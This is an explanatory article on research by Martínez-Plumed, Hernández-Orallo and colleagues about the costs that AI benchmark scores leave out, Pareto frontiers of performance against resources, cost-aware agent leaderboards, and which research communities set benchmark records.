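# Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues on measuring AI progress beyond benchmark scores

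## What a benchmark score leaves out, and how the 2018 paper counts it

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed task with a dataset and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In the well-known ImageNet image-classification challenge, entrants train a program on about 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 categories, run it on 100,000 others, and report how often it picks the wrong category. The best score reported on a benchmark by a given date is called the state of the art, or SOTA. Charts of SOTA scores over time are among the most common evidence of progress in AI.

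Two studies by Fernando Martínez-Plumed, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examine what such charts omit. One, from 2021, covers the groups of researchers who set the records. The other covers what a system consumes to reach its score, such as data, computing and human labour. It first appeared in 2018 as *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, and a revised version followed in 2022 as *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*. The revision keeps the argument, adds two resources to the original eight, and increases the case studies from two to four.

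Martínez-Plumed is an associate professor of computer science at the Technical University of Valencia and has worked on policy projects with the European Commission, according to the OECD's page *Fernando Martínez-Plumed*. Hernández-Orallo is a professor at the same university, on partial leave, and Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, according to his homepage.

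### Four complaints about score-chasing

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues want to keep benchmarks, but they worry that researchers concentrate on improving scores, which track scientific progress and social value only loosely. Both versions of the paper raise four complaints: benchmark tasks represent the field poorly, systems become over-specialised, results are hard to reproduce, and scores leave out the resources used to achieve them.

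A later review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks. The reviewers started from one critical article, followed its references and citations, and kept only publications whose main subject was criticism. They all work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and one, Emilia Gómez, has written several papers with Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo. Because the sample includes only criticism, it can show that a complaint was still being made in 2024 and provide measured examples of it, but it can't establish what share of benchmarks is at fault.

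It was still disputed whether the tasks represent anything important. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues objected that benchmarks vary in how well they represent the basic problems of a subfield, and that most do little to encourage new theory or explanation. Critics now often call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its makers claim. Eriksson and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to testing language models with professional exams because lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions and such questions happen to suit the models. They also cite a 2023 study in which Blagec and colleagues compared clinical benchmarks with the stated needs of medical practitioners and found no benchmarks for the tasks practitioners wanted most urgently.

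Systems become over-specialised when a benchmark becomes the target, because researchers tune them to it and neglect other qualities. A generality score might correct this, but in the 2022 version the authors concede that how to define one remains an open question. A score that gives nearly all its weight to a few tasks does not measure generality. Weighting all conceivable tasks equally is also unhelpful, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every method does equally well on average over all possible problems.

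With language models, the problem can arise without any tuning, because the huge collections of text they learn from may include the test questions. Eriksson and colleagues report that when Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 in 2023 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, it regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after that date. This suggests that it had memorised the answers. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that developers had reported how much training and test data overlapped for only 9 of 30 models.

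The complaint about reproducibility has the strongest numerical evidence. Reuel and colleagues, whose 2024 study the review also covers, examined 24 language-model benchmarks. Only four provided scripts for replicating the results, and no more than ten had multiple evaluation runs or reported statistical significance. Without repeated runs, a reader cannot tell whether a slightly higher record score is due to chance.

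The evidence for the complaint about resources is thinner. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues revised their paper, they could already point to DAWNBench and MLPerf as exceptions, since both benchmarks take account of computing time as well as model quality. Eriksson and colleagues cite an argument by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that leaderboards, by ignoring practical utility, have let very energy-inefficient models reach the top. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. This is one argument and one anecdote, although the anecdote is telling because the score alone doesn't show how much was spent. Eriksson and colleagues mention many proposed remedies but still judge all the problems in their review unresolved.

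### Counting the resources

The idea that a score means little without its conditions is older than the 2018 paper. Miles Brundage pointed out in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) that an algorithm performs differently on an average home computer than on the world's largest cluster, and that either result may be the relevant one. He therefore preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural. He also counted needing less human help as progress. If two systems have the same score, one that a non-expert can apply to a new problem represents more progress than one that needs a graduate student's labour.

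Brundage later co-authored the 2018 paper, which lists the resources that a benchmark score leaves out. The paper defines a resource as anything of value that a system needs from someone during development or deployment. The examples in the table follow the 2022 version.

| Resource | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Measurements, queries, labelled and unlabelled examples | A self-driving car needs live traffic information |
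| Knowledge | Rules, constraints and preferences that someone must supply | A spam filter needs its user to specify how costly each kind of mistake is |
| Software | The main algorithm, its libraries, the operating system | A planning program relies on a separate logic solver |
| Hardware | Computers, sensors, motors, batteries | A drone may need a 3D radar where a camera will not do |
| Manipulation | Hands-on human help | A technician recalibrates a robot or oversees it as it works |
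| Computation | Processor time | A simple nearest-neighbour classifier computes the distance from each new item to every stored one |
| Network | Communication between machines | A delivery service has to keep all its drones online |
| Time | Calendar time, including waiting | A digital assistant needs weeks of data to find weekly patterns |
| Load (added in 2022) | The size of the model, in parameters or memory | One version of the image network GoogLeNet has 7 million parameters and takes up 40 megabytes |
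| Energy (added in 2022) | Power for building or running the system | A personal assistant draws up to 2.2 watts while listening for its keyword and 0.4 watts when idle |

Time differs from labour and computing. A developer who needs a season's worth of data cannot get it sooner by hiring more people, although a simulation or old data from another field may serve as a substitute.

The table leaves out fairness, privacy and transparency. In the 2022 version, the authors explain that these have more to do with trust and ethics than with the overall cost of a system, and that researchers neglect them less than they used to. They say an analyst may add them where a regulation applies or where a developer has to trade them against performance. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because meeting a privacy rule costs a company money during development, which is the paper's own test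 for a resource. Elsewhere in the text, the authors also name user privacy and opaque decisions among the side effects of AI that deserve attention.

The boundaries between the resources are also fuzzy, as the authors admit. People produce the labels on a set of photographs, yet an analyst might enter the labels under data and leave manipulation blank. Teaching a robot might go under knowledge. The 2022 version treats this as harmless as long as every resource appears somewhere in the account. That guards against omissions, but anyone who adds up the entries may count something twice. If a developer pays 2,000 euros for labels and the analyst enters the price under data and the labellers' wages under manipulation, the total includes the same work twice. The 2022 additions increase this risk. A company that rents computing by the hour already pays for electricity in the rental price, so a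 separate entry for energy is useful for estimating emissions but inflates the total cost.

Fuzzy boundaries also affect what gets credit for progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a habit of using "algorithmic progress" for any reduction in the computing needed for a given capability, even when better data caused it, and calls the term a bit of a misnomer. The label doesn't change the total saving, but a forecast that assumes algorithms will keep improving may be wrong if the gains came from a supply of good data that runs out.

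### When one number is enough

A user can sometimes combine a system's performance and the resources it uses into a single number. Both versions of the paper do this with a utility function, written U(ψ, r), which assigns higher numbers to systems the user prefers. The Greek letter ψ (psi) stands for performance, which is often one figure, such as an error rate, but may have several components. The letter r stands for the amounts of all the resources: r_d for data, r_k for knowledge, r_s for software, r_h for hardware, r_m for manipulation, r_c for computation, r_n for network and r_t for time.

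In the simplest case the function splits into a benefit and a series of costs:

U(ψ, r) = B(ψ) − Σₓ Cₓ(rₓ)

B(ψ) is the value of the performance to this user. For each resource x, rₓ is the amount the system uses, and Cₓ converts that amount into a cost. Each resource has its own conversion because an hour of an expert's time and an hour of processor time have different prices. The Σ sign means the costs are added together. For a firm, B might be revenue in euros and each Cₓ an expense in euros. Suppose a percentage point of accuracy is worth 1,000 euros a year to the firm. A new system that gains half a point but needs 800 euros more in computing sets a record on the leaderboard and leaves the firm 300 euros worse off.

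This separable form assumes that the cost of one resource does not depend on the others, which is often untrue. A drone's radar and processor, for example, draw on the same battery, so extra computation reduces flying time more when the radar is already on board. The general form U(ψ, r) can accommodate such cases, but whoever uses it has to work out how the resources interact.

The 2018 paper gives two conditions for representing a user's preferences with a single number. The preferences must be complete, so that the user can compare any two systems, and transitive, so that a user who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. These conditions are enough for a finite list of systems. When scores and costs vary continuously, the standard theory also requires the preferences to be continuous. The textbook exception is a user who always takes the higher score, however small the gain, and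 looks at cost only to break ties, as a leaderboard might. These preferences are complete and transitive, but no single number can represent them.

A more practical obstacle is that users differ. The paper calls anyone who uses or builds on an AI result a "receiver", and receivers range from governments to individual researchers. A large technology company may profit from a method that uses much more computing for a modest speed-up, while a start-up has no use for it. Averaging their utilities would not show how useful the method is to either of them. For such cases, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues fall back on the Pareto frontier, the set of systems for which no other system is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one.

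### Costs over the life of a system

A system's costs do not all fall at the same time. In both versions the authors follow a system through four stages: its makers conceive it, produce it, reproduce it for users, and replicate it in new applications. They put the first two stages together as the system cost, which someone pays once. The application cost covers the other two and comes round again with each new user or task. Hence:

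total cost = system cost + the sum of the application costs

In their example, some early speech recognition systems needed hours of extra customisation for each user, and later general systems did not.

Two invented systems with the same benchmark score illustrate the formula. System A costs 100 to build and 5 for each user, while system B costs 400 to build and 1 for each user. With 10 users, A costs 150 and B costs 410. At 75 users, both cost 475. With 1,000 users, A costs 5,100 and B costs 1,400, or 5.10 per user against 1.40. As the number of users grows, the initial outlay adds less to the average cost per user, which approaches the application cost.

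If each "user" is a new language or a new kind of document, the same arithmetic can measure the benefit of generality. B is more general because adapting it to the next task takes less work, and this saving outweighs the extra 300 spent on building it from the 76th task onwards. This partly avoids the difficulty of defining a score for generality, but an analyst still has to decide which tasks to include and how many will arise. The answer is sensitive to the estimates. If adapting B took 3 per task instead of 1, the break-even point would rise from 75 tasks to 150.

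The choice between A and B also depends on who pays. If the developer bears the system cost and the users bear the application cost, the developer spends 100 on A or 400 on B, and so has a reason to build A even for a market of 1,000. B would save the users 4,000 in total, but no one has both the money and a reason to build it unless the developer can charge for part of that saving.

The paper's two notions of repeating a result rest on the same distinction between one setting and many. Specific reproducibility means that another researcher gets the same result under the same conditions and with the same procedures, which in AI requires all the code and data. General replicability means that the technique also works on other problems or for other users, once the resources needed to adapt it are counted. Systems A and B could both be reproducible, since anyone with the code and test data would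 get the published score, but they differ in what it takes to use them elsewhere. Replication also allows the details to vary. The 2022 version gives the example of approximate computation in neural networks, where engineers accept less exact arithmetic and get nearly the same accuracy with much less computing.

Some burdens fall on people who had no say in the design. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of automated call centres. Companies saved on wages by replacing staff with recorded menus and voice recognition, while callers lost time and patience. The 2022 version states that this was clearly not an improvement for everyone concerned, even if it raised profits. Users of navigation software and personal assistants may lose skills they no longer practise or simplify their speech to suit the machine. Later developers are also burdened when they have to maintain hurried code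 or make sense of poorly explained research.

The 2018 paper gives no figures for these outside costs, and its utility function includes them only if whoever draws up the account decides to count the people affected. A call-centre operator can fill in every Cₓ correctly and still report a gain, because the callers' lost minutes are not among the operator's expenses.

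## Comparing systems on performance and cost together

The Pareto frontier leaves out any system that another dominates. Suppose system A scores 60 at a cost of 100, B scores 80 at 300, and C scores 55 at 200. A dominates C because it scores higher and costs less. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the frontier, and a buyer has to decide whether 20 more points are worth an extra 200.

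Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, first apply the idea to MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They plot error rates from 22 papers against power consumption and find that most of the systems are dominated. The exceptions include some special-purpose chips designed for low energy use.

### Three kinds of progress

A new system counts as progress if it moves the frontier for a known group of receivers. It may score higher with the same resources, or reach the same score with less data, computation or human help. The authors exclude moves into extreme regions that no receiver values, because the system that uses the fewest resources is always on the frontier, however badly it works. For example, a program that guesses at random uses almost no resources, so no other system outscores it without using more.

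The authors also give credit to some systems slightly below the frontier. One reason is flexibility. A user who wants something between A and B could use each half the time, which in favourable cases gives a score of 70 at a cost of 200. A single adjustable system that scores 68 at the same cost performs slightly worse, but the user doesn't have to run two systems, and other users can set it to the trade-off they prefer.

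The other ground is diversity. A method that works very differently from the dominant one may be worth pursuing even if it is a little worse today, because it could move the frontier later if the dominant approach stalls. The 2018 paper gives Atari methods that use genetic programming or planning as examples.

The authors do not define how close to the frontier "slightly under" is, or how different a method must be to count as diverse, so the inventor of almost any losing system could claim that it is diverse. An analyst can check from a table of figures whether a system moves the frontier, but a reviewer has to judge whether it is flexible or diverse.

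### Straight lines and steps

Whether a user can really get 70 points for 200 depends on what the costs pay for. If a user picks A or B at random with equal probability, the expected performance is the average of the two:

ψ(AB) = 0.5ψ(A) + 0.5ψ(B)

If the costs are fees for use, they average in the same way, and the mixture costs 200. By changing the proportions, the user can reach any point on the straight line between A and B. If the costs are for training, however, the user has to train both systems before choosing between them:

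r(AB) = r(A) + r(B)

The mixture then costs 400 and scores 70, which is worse than B alone. No combination helps a user with a budget of 200, who has to use A. The frontier is flat from A until the budget reaches 300, then jumps to B.

The choice between a stepped frontier and a straight line affects which systems are on the frontier. A system that scores 65 at a cost of 200 is on the stepped frontier, since A scores less and B costs more, but it is below the straight line, which passes through 70 at that cost.

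### Go

The first case study covers DeepMind's board-game programs: four versions of AlphaGo (Fan, Lee, Master and Zero) and AlphaZero. The authors compare them on performance, computation and human help. Performance is the Elo rating, an estimate of playing strength based on game results. For computation, they convert different processors to a common unit, counting one second-generation TPU (Google's AI chip) as 36 graphics processors (GPUs) or 180 ordinary processors (CPUs). They measure human help by the Elo rating of the players the program learned from, which is a rough proxy because it ignores how many of those players' games the program needed.

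In 2018 the authors placed AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero on the frontier. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* replaces AlphaGo Lee with AlphaGo Master. The authors discard both AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee because AlphaGo Zero plays better, uses less computation and did not learn from human players. The systems and axes are the same in both versions, so the change probably comes from different estimates of computation. They draw this frontier in steps because their computation figures include training as well as play.

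The 2022 comparison also omits the computation that the programs used to generate training data by playing against themselves. The authors explain that only the AlphaZero paper states this amount clearly, but their appendix says that self-play took most of the computation behind Master, Zero and AlphaZero. The omission is serious because AlphaGo Zero's main innovation was to learn from self-play instead of human games, which replaced human help with computation. The chart includes the reduction in human help but omits much of the computation that replaced it. The claim that Zero needed less computation than Fan and Lee is therefore based on only the smaller part of what Zero used.

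AlphaZero is off the frontier in both versions, although many people regard it as a breakthrough. Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain this discrepancy by AlphaZero's generality. The AlphaGo programs played only Go, while AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A frontier for Go alone doesn't reflect this, but an account that included the cost of adapting each program to the other two games would.

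### Atari

The second case study uses the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games that programs learn to play from the images on the screen. The 2022 appendix lists training times and scores for 33 entries, which is enough to work out the frontier. The score is the median over the games, with each game normalised against human play. The table shows six of the entries. Its last column is a recalculation, the listed days multiplied by the number of processors or workers running in parallel.

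| System | CPU-days in the appendix | Median score | Training frames (millions) | CPU-days counting parallel workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES (1 hour) | 0.0416 | 40.18 | 1,000 | 30 |
| A3C (1 day) | 1 | 78.53 | 320 | 16 |
| REACTOR | 2 | 185.95 | 200 | 22 |
| REACTOR 500M | 4 | 291.74 | 500 | 44 |
| Best Linear | 17 | 14.04 | 0.15 | 17 |
| Rainbow | 40 | 232.46 | 200 | 40 or 50 |

With the CPU-day figures in the appendix, the stepped frontier consists of ES, A3C and the two REACTOR runs. Rainbow drops off it because REACTOR 500M scores higher with a tenth of the computation.

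The authors use straight lines here. They reason that a user could train one system on half of the games and another on the rest, and so pay half of each training cost, provided that learning one game does not help with another. On this view A3C drops out too. The line from ES to REACTOR passes through a score of about 111.5 at 1 CPU-day:

40.18 + (1 − 0.0416) / (2 − 0.0416) × (185.95 − 40.18) ≈ 111.5

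A3C scores only 78.53 for the same computation. However, the argument for the straight line works for average scores, and the appendix reports medians. The median of a mixture depends on which games each system plays, so it can be well above or below the point on the line. The steps are therefore safer for this table.

The authors name Best Linear, a simple method from 2012, as part of the frontier, but by their own figures ES dominates it, scoring nearly three times as high with about a four-hundredth of the CPU-days. Best Linear has the fewest training frames, 150,000 against 50 million or more for most of the others. If systems are compared on training frames instead of computation, Best Linear and Rainbow both join the frontier. ES is no longer on it, because it uses the most frames despite using the fewest CPU-days.

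A larger problem is that the CPU-days column records elapsed days for the CPU systems and ignores how many processors ran at once. The appendix lists ES with a single worker. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) report in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that they cut the time to about an hour per game by using 720 CPUs, or 30 CPU-days. They also say that ES needed about as much neural-network computation as the one-day A3C run, but the appendix figures for the two differ by a factor of 24.

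Counting the workers changes the ranking. A3C now uses the least compute of the six, at 16 CPU-days, and both A3C and REACTOR dominate ES. Rainbow's place depends on how its 10 GPU-days are converted. The appendix converts them to 40 CPU-days, although it also converts 8 GPU-days to 40 for other systems. At 40, Rainbow uses slightly less compute than REACTOR 500M and returns to the stepped frontier, but at 50, the figure that a consistent conversion gives, it stays off. These totals are rough because they treat every worker as one equally fast CPU, but they are enough to remove ES from a frontier on which both versions of the paper place it.

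The advantage of ES was that it cut the wait from a day to an hour. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues include calendar time in their list of resources, but in 2018 they marked it as not applicable to the Atari systems.

### The research gradient

The authors also trace how performance and costs change across successive systems, and call the direction of this change the research gradient. In Go, researchers moved mainly towards higher performance. In Atari, the authors see researchers disregarding computation early on and then growing more concerned with efficiency.

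The Atari trend looks weaker when parallel workers are counted. The appendix lists most 2015 systems at 40 CPU-days and the A3C and REACTOR runs of 2016 and 2017 at between 1 and 4. With the workers included, the later runs range from 16 to 64, so researchers did not cut computation tenfold or more. Efficiency still improved, since Nature DQN scored 92.67 in 2015 with 40 CPU-days, and REACTOR scored twice as high with 22, including its workers.

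### ImageNet and voice assistants

For ImageNet, the image-classification challenge, the 2022 version covers 21 neural networks. They are hard to compare because some papers give the training time, while others give the number of arithmetic operations needed to classify one image. These figures differ in more than their units, since a developer trains a network once and a user runs it for every image. The authors therefore drew on outside comparisons that had tested networks under controlled conditions. On that evidence, they place the Inception networks, DenseNet and the small MobileNet networks on the frontier.

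On a chart of scores over time, many networks introduced after 2017, such as MobileNet, look like failures because their error rates were higher than the existing record. The chart doesn't show that their designers had accepted some errors in exchange for a much smaller network that could run on phones and other devices with little computing power.

The authors could not draw any frontier for the voice assistants Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant. The companies did not directly document any of the relevant resources or follow a common standard for measuring performance. The authors had to rely on outside tests, including one that put about 5,000 questions to each assistant. Google Assistant on smartphones attempted almost 80% of them in 2018 and got over 90% of those right. Alexa attempted about 20% in 2017 and over 50% a year later. The authors found energy figures only for the devices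 in people's homes, which cost less than a dollar a month to power. The companies rarely disclose how much energy their servers use, and the authors suggest that regulation may be necessary.

### The trouble with many dimensions

As an analyst adds dimensions, fewer systems dominate each other, and the frontier can become too crowded to be useful. Take 20 systems whose scores and costs are independent random numbers. Arrange them from cheapest to dearest. A system is on the frontier if it scores higher than every cheaper one, and the chance that the k-th system has the best score so far is 1/k. The expected number on the frontier is therefore

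1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

With a third independent criterion, the average number of undominated systems rises to about 7.3 of the 20, and with a fourth to about 11. The 2022 list has ten resources, which makes eleven criteria when performance is included. If all eleven were independent, 19.8 of the 20 systems would be undominated on average, and a frontier that includes nearly every system can't be used to identify progress.

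Real criteria are correlated. Systems that need a lot of data usually also need a lot of computation, which makes dominance more common. But higher scores usually require more resources, which makes dominance rarer. The exact numbers will differ, but adding dimensions still puts more systems on the frontier.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues can reply that no receiver cares about every dimension. They say that only some will be relevant to a given technology, and their main criterion for progress refers to a known group of receivers. The developer of a phone app may care only about accuracy, model size and battery use, and not about how many workers trained the network. This answers the objection for that developer, but it also means that each kind of receiver has its own frontier and the whole field has no single one. An analyst should choose the receiver before looking at the results, because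 a company that is free to pick the dimensions afterwards can nearly always find some on which its product is undominated.

### Leaderboards that show cost

Several leaderboards now plot score against cost, usually the price of the computing needed to run a system. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it use tools. They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks at a total cost of about $40,000. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark, and on average less than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. That low share is not very informative by itself, because with a dozen systems and two unrelated criteria, chance alone would put about a quarter of the systems on a stepped frontier.

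Kapoor and colleagues connect agents on the frontier with straight lines. This suits their case because users pay per task and can split tasks between two agents, for example sending 30% to one and 70% to the other. They also include the option of using no agent, which has zero cost and zero accuracy. This removes many cheap, nearly useless systems that would otherwise stay on the frontier.

Prices are a convenient measure of cost, but they depend on sellers' decisions as well as on technology. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for 3 of 8 benchmarks when they counted tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but for only one when they counted dollars. A lower price per token also doesn't always mean a lower cost per task. According to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*, Sonnet 5 had lower token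 prices than Opus 4.8 but cost more per task, $2.29 against about $1.97, because it used far more tokens. It also scored lower, 53 against 56. Those figures come from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that publishes the average cost per task and the output speed alongside its combined score.

A position on the frontier may also be due to chance. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, re-analysed seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and compared each run on the frontier with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 cases they could not establish a difference in accuracy. On one set of 48 programming tasks, a run costing $34.16 was 14.6 percentage points behind the leader, which cost $170.78, and even this gap was not statistically significant. This is mostly because there are few tasks. Even if one system solves every task on which the two differ,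 there must be at least six such tasks for the gap to be significant, since the probability of one system solving all six by luck is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With 48 tasks, that requires a gap of at least 12.5 percentage points.

The published costs contain errors too. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated them from the logs and found that the typical figure was right, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because cached tokens were counted twice. Costs on some leaderboards cannot be checked this way. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard lacks the detail needed to track the cost of each run.

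These charts mostly leave out development costs. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, calculates cost from retail prices. It caps the cost of running a submission at $10,000 but doesn't limit the computation or capital used to develop the underlying models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so readers can't see whether spending more would have raised the scores. At the cheap end, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task.

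A retail price combines the seller's hardware, electricity and computing costs in one figure, which is enough for a buyer comparing bills. It does not show how much energy a system used or how much data its developers collected. Waiting time is also hard to measure. Kapoor and colleagues ran so many tests in parallel that they do not consider their timings representative of normal use. Even the recalculated costs from Srinivasan and Menzies leave out hosting, external tools and human review. An hour of an engineer's time checking the code from a $34 run may cost more than the run.

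## Who sets the records: the 2021 study of 25 benchmarks

In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) studied the people who build AI systems, whom leaderboards that plot score against cost leave out. They asked which groups of researchers set records, and how groups react to their own records and to those of others. The same four researchers had presented an earlier version, *The Scientometrics of AI Benchmarks* (2020), at a workshop on evaluating progress in AI.

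### From scores to communities

The data came from Papers With Code, a website that gathered scores from research papers and listed them by benchmark. The researchers chose 25 popular benchmarks with around 2,000 results and linked each result to the paper that reported it. The benchmarks include ImageNet, the SQuAD reading-comprehension questions, the LibriSpeech recordings and the Atari games. Most of the others consist of images, video or text, so the sample is of little use for judging robotics or planning.

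The SOTA front is the line through a benchmark's record scores in date order. A SOTA jump is a result that beats the previous record, and a community succeeds by contributing jumps. The table shows five invented results from two communities, X and Y.

| Order | Community | Score | Record after this result | SOTA jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 70 | 70 | Yes |
| 2 | Y | 68 | 70 | No |
| 3 | Y | 74 | 74 | Yes |
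| 4 | X | 73 | 74 | No |
| 5 | Y | 79 | 79 | Yes |

Y has two jumps from three results, and X has one from two. X's first result counted as a jump only because there was no record to beat. X's second system scored three points higher than its first but added nothing to the front, because Y had already reached 74.

To decide who belongs to which community, the researchers started from the authors of the papers. Two people who sign the same paper have a link, and a program can search the resulting network for groups with many links inside them and few to the outside. The 2021 paper cites a standard method for this, which Clauset, Newman and Moore published in 2004. The program begins with every person in a separate group. At each step it merges the two groups whose union most increases a quantity called modularity, and it stops when no merger would increase it further. Modularity is

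Q = Σ_c [ L_c/m − (d_c/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the network, L_c is the number of links inside group c, and d_c is the total number of links that members of c have, counted person by person. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share that would be expected to fall there if everyone kept the same number of links but had them with random people.

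Suppose two teams of three each write a paper, and one person from each team also writes a paper with the other. The network has seven links, three inside each team and one between them. Q is 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36, if the teams are separate groups, and 0 if all six people are in one group, so the method keeps the teams apart. If the two teams wrote many more papers together, the method would eventually merge them, and two people who had never shared a paper would then be in the same community. This is consistent with how Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe their communities, as links "beyond the standard co-authorship relations".

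A known weakness of modularity, however, is that in a large network it tends to merge small groups that have only a few links between them. Two or three separate teams can then look like one collaboration between several institutions, which could affect a study that compares multi-institution communities with others.

The researchers then explored a series of hypotheses about how communities behave. Testing many hypotheses raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real effects, the chance of at least one is 64%. The paper cites Bonferroni, whose correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for each of 20 tests would be 0.25%.

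The study's references also include the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. Applied to records, the index would be 0.40 if one community held six of ten records and four others held one each, and 0.10 if ten communities held one each.

### Hybrid communities and technology companies

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that communities were more likely to improve the state of the art if they were hybrids of universities and companies, included several institutions, or persevered. *AI research* (2021), a summary of the study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that a community was more likely to succeed if it included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. The centre helped to produce the study, so its summary is not an independent assessment.

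Ott and colleagues report in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) that the study found successful hybrid communities mostly brought American or Asian universities together with technology companies. This finding is hard to turn into a ranking of countries, because when a Chinese university and an American company set a record together, an analyst who counts by country has to split the credit, count it twice or give it all to one country.

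The success of hybrid communities has at least two possible explanations. A company may supply computing, data and engineers that a university could not afford. Or companies may prefer to work with university groups that were already doing well, in which case those groups would have set many of the records anyway. A university needs to know which explanation is right to judge whether an industrial partner would help. Comparing hybrid communities with others can't settle this, but following the same groups before and after they acquired a partner would help.

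If the first explanation is right, the SOTA front partly measures budgets. A university team that matches a company's score with a hundredth of the compute does not appear on the front if the company published first.

The researchers also report that improving the state of the art becomes a "watershed" for many community members, meaning that their research activity differs before and after the record. A researcher who sets a record may gain money and colleagues and continue working on the benchmark, or may get a job offer elsewhere and leave it. The finding is about individual members, and a community can keep submitting results after some of the people behind its record have left.

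### Jumps and breakthroughs

The abstract of the workshop version lists "activity, breakthroughs and efficiency", while the 2021 abstract replaces "breakthroughs" with "performance jumps". The new term is better because a SOTA jump can be tiny. On a test of 10,000 images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so a new record that is 0.1 points higher may be due to the choice of test images. It still adds a step to the front, and counting jumps without considering their size gives it the same weight as a gain of five points.

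The European Commission nevertheless calls any result that outperforms an existing benchmark a "breakthrough". It mainly recommends judging breakthroughs on several dimensions instead of benchmark performance alone, much as the 2018 paper had proposed for resources. This would give some credit to results below the front, such as those of the small MobileNet networks.

The Commission is also concerned about incentives, because more careers and project funding may depend on a benchmark as it becomes more influential. Very fast progress may then be a sign that researchers are overfitting, or tuning their systems too closely to the test. Researchers respond by replacing the benchmark with a harder one, and the same thing can happen again. The Commission calls this a "challenge-solve-and-replace" dynamic.

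Overfitting also affects who counts as successful. A community that has worked on the same dataset for years learns the dataset's quirks, such as labelling errors or categories that are easy to confuse. Some of the community's later records may come from this knowledge, and a newcomer with a better general method could still score lower. The SOTA front doesn't show whether a record came from a better method or from familiarity with the dataset.

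### More attempts, more records

Chance alone could produce the finding on perseverance. Suppose every attempt has a 10% chance of setting a record, whoever makes it. A community that tries five times fails every time with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it has a 41% chance of setting at least one record. With ten attempts, the chance is 65%. These communities are four to six times more likely to have a record than one that tries once, even though they are no better at research and learn nothing between attempts.

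Neither the abstract nor the Commission's summary mentions a correction for the number of attempts. The simplest correction is to divide each community's records by its results. In the invented case, the community with five attempts would average half a record, or 0.1 per attempt, the same as the community that tried once. The study does report results on efficiency, and records per result would be a natural measure of it. If persevering communities also did better on that measure, chance would be a much weaker explanation.

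The same arithmetic applies to communities with several institutions. Suppose five university teams each try once, and each has a 10% chance of setting a record. If the clustering program puts all five in one community, that community has a 41% chance of at least one record, even though the teams have done nothing differently. Larger communities will usually include more institutions and submit more results, so an analyst has to account for size before concluding that collaboration helps.

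A fixed 10% chance is itself a simplification, because records get harder to set as results accumulate. If scores were random and there was no progress at all, the k-th result would set a record with probability 1/k, as in the earlier example of 20 random systems. For a benchmark with 80 results, that gives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/80 ≈ 5.0

records on average. The first five results account for 2.3 of them, and the last five for only 0.06. Real scores improve over time, so real benchmarks should have more records, and later ones, than this. But communities that arrive early have an advantage, and they have also had the most time to accumulate results. Some of them may look persevering and successful simply because they were there at the start.

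Success may also cause persistence. Suppose 1,000 groups each try once and 100 of them set a record. Those 100 get funding and try four more times, while the other 900 give up. The groups with five results are then exactly the groups with a record. An analyst looking only at the totals would find a perfect association between persistence and success, even though the extra attempts all came after the records.

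Perseverance can also look like a handicap. If each of the 1,000 groups is willing to try five times but stops as soon as it sets a record, 656 will reach a fifth attempt and only about 66 of those will succeed, while every group with fewer than five results will have a record. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that persevering communities did better, which suggests that communities did not usually stop after their first record, though individual members may have.

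The order of events could help to separate these explanations. If groups learn by persevering, their chance of setting a record should rise from the first attempt to the fifth, adjusted for the growing difficulty of setting one. If success causes persistence, groups that set a record on their first attempt should make more later attempts than groups that did not. The Papers With Code data contain dates, so an analyst could check both.

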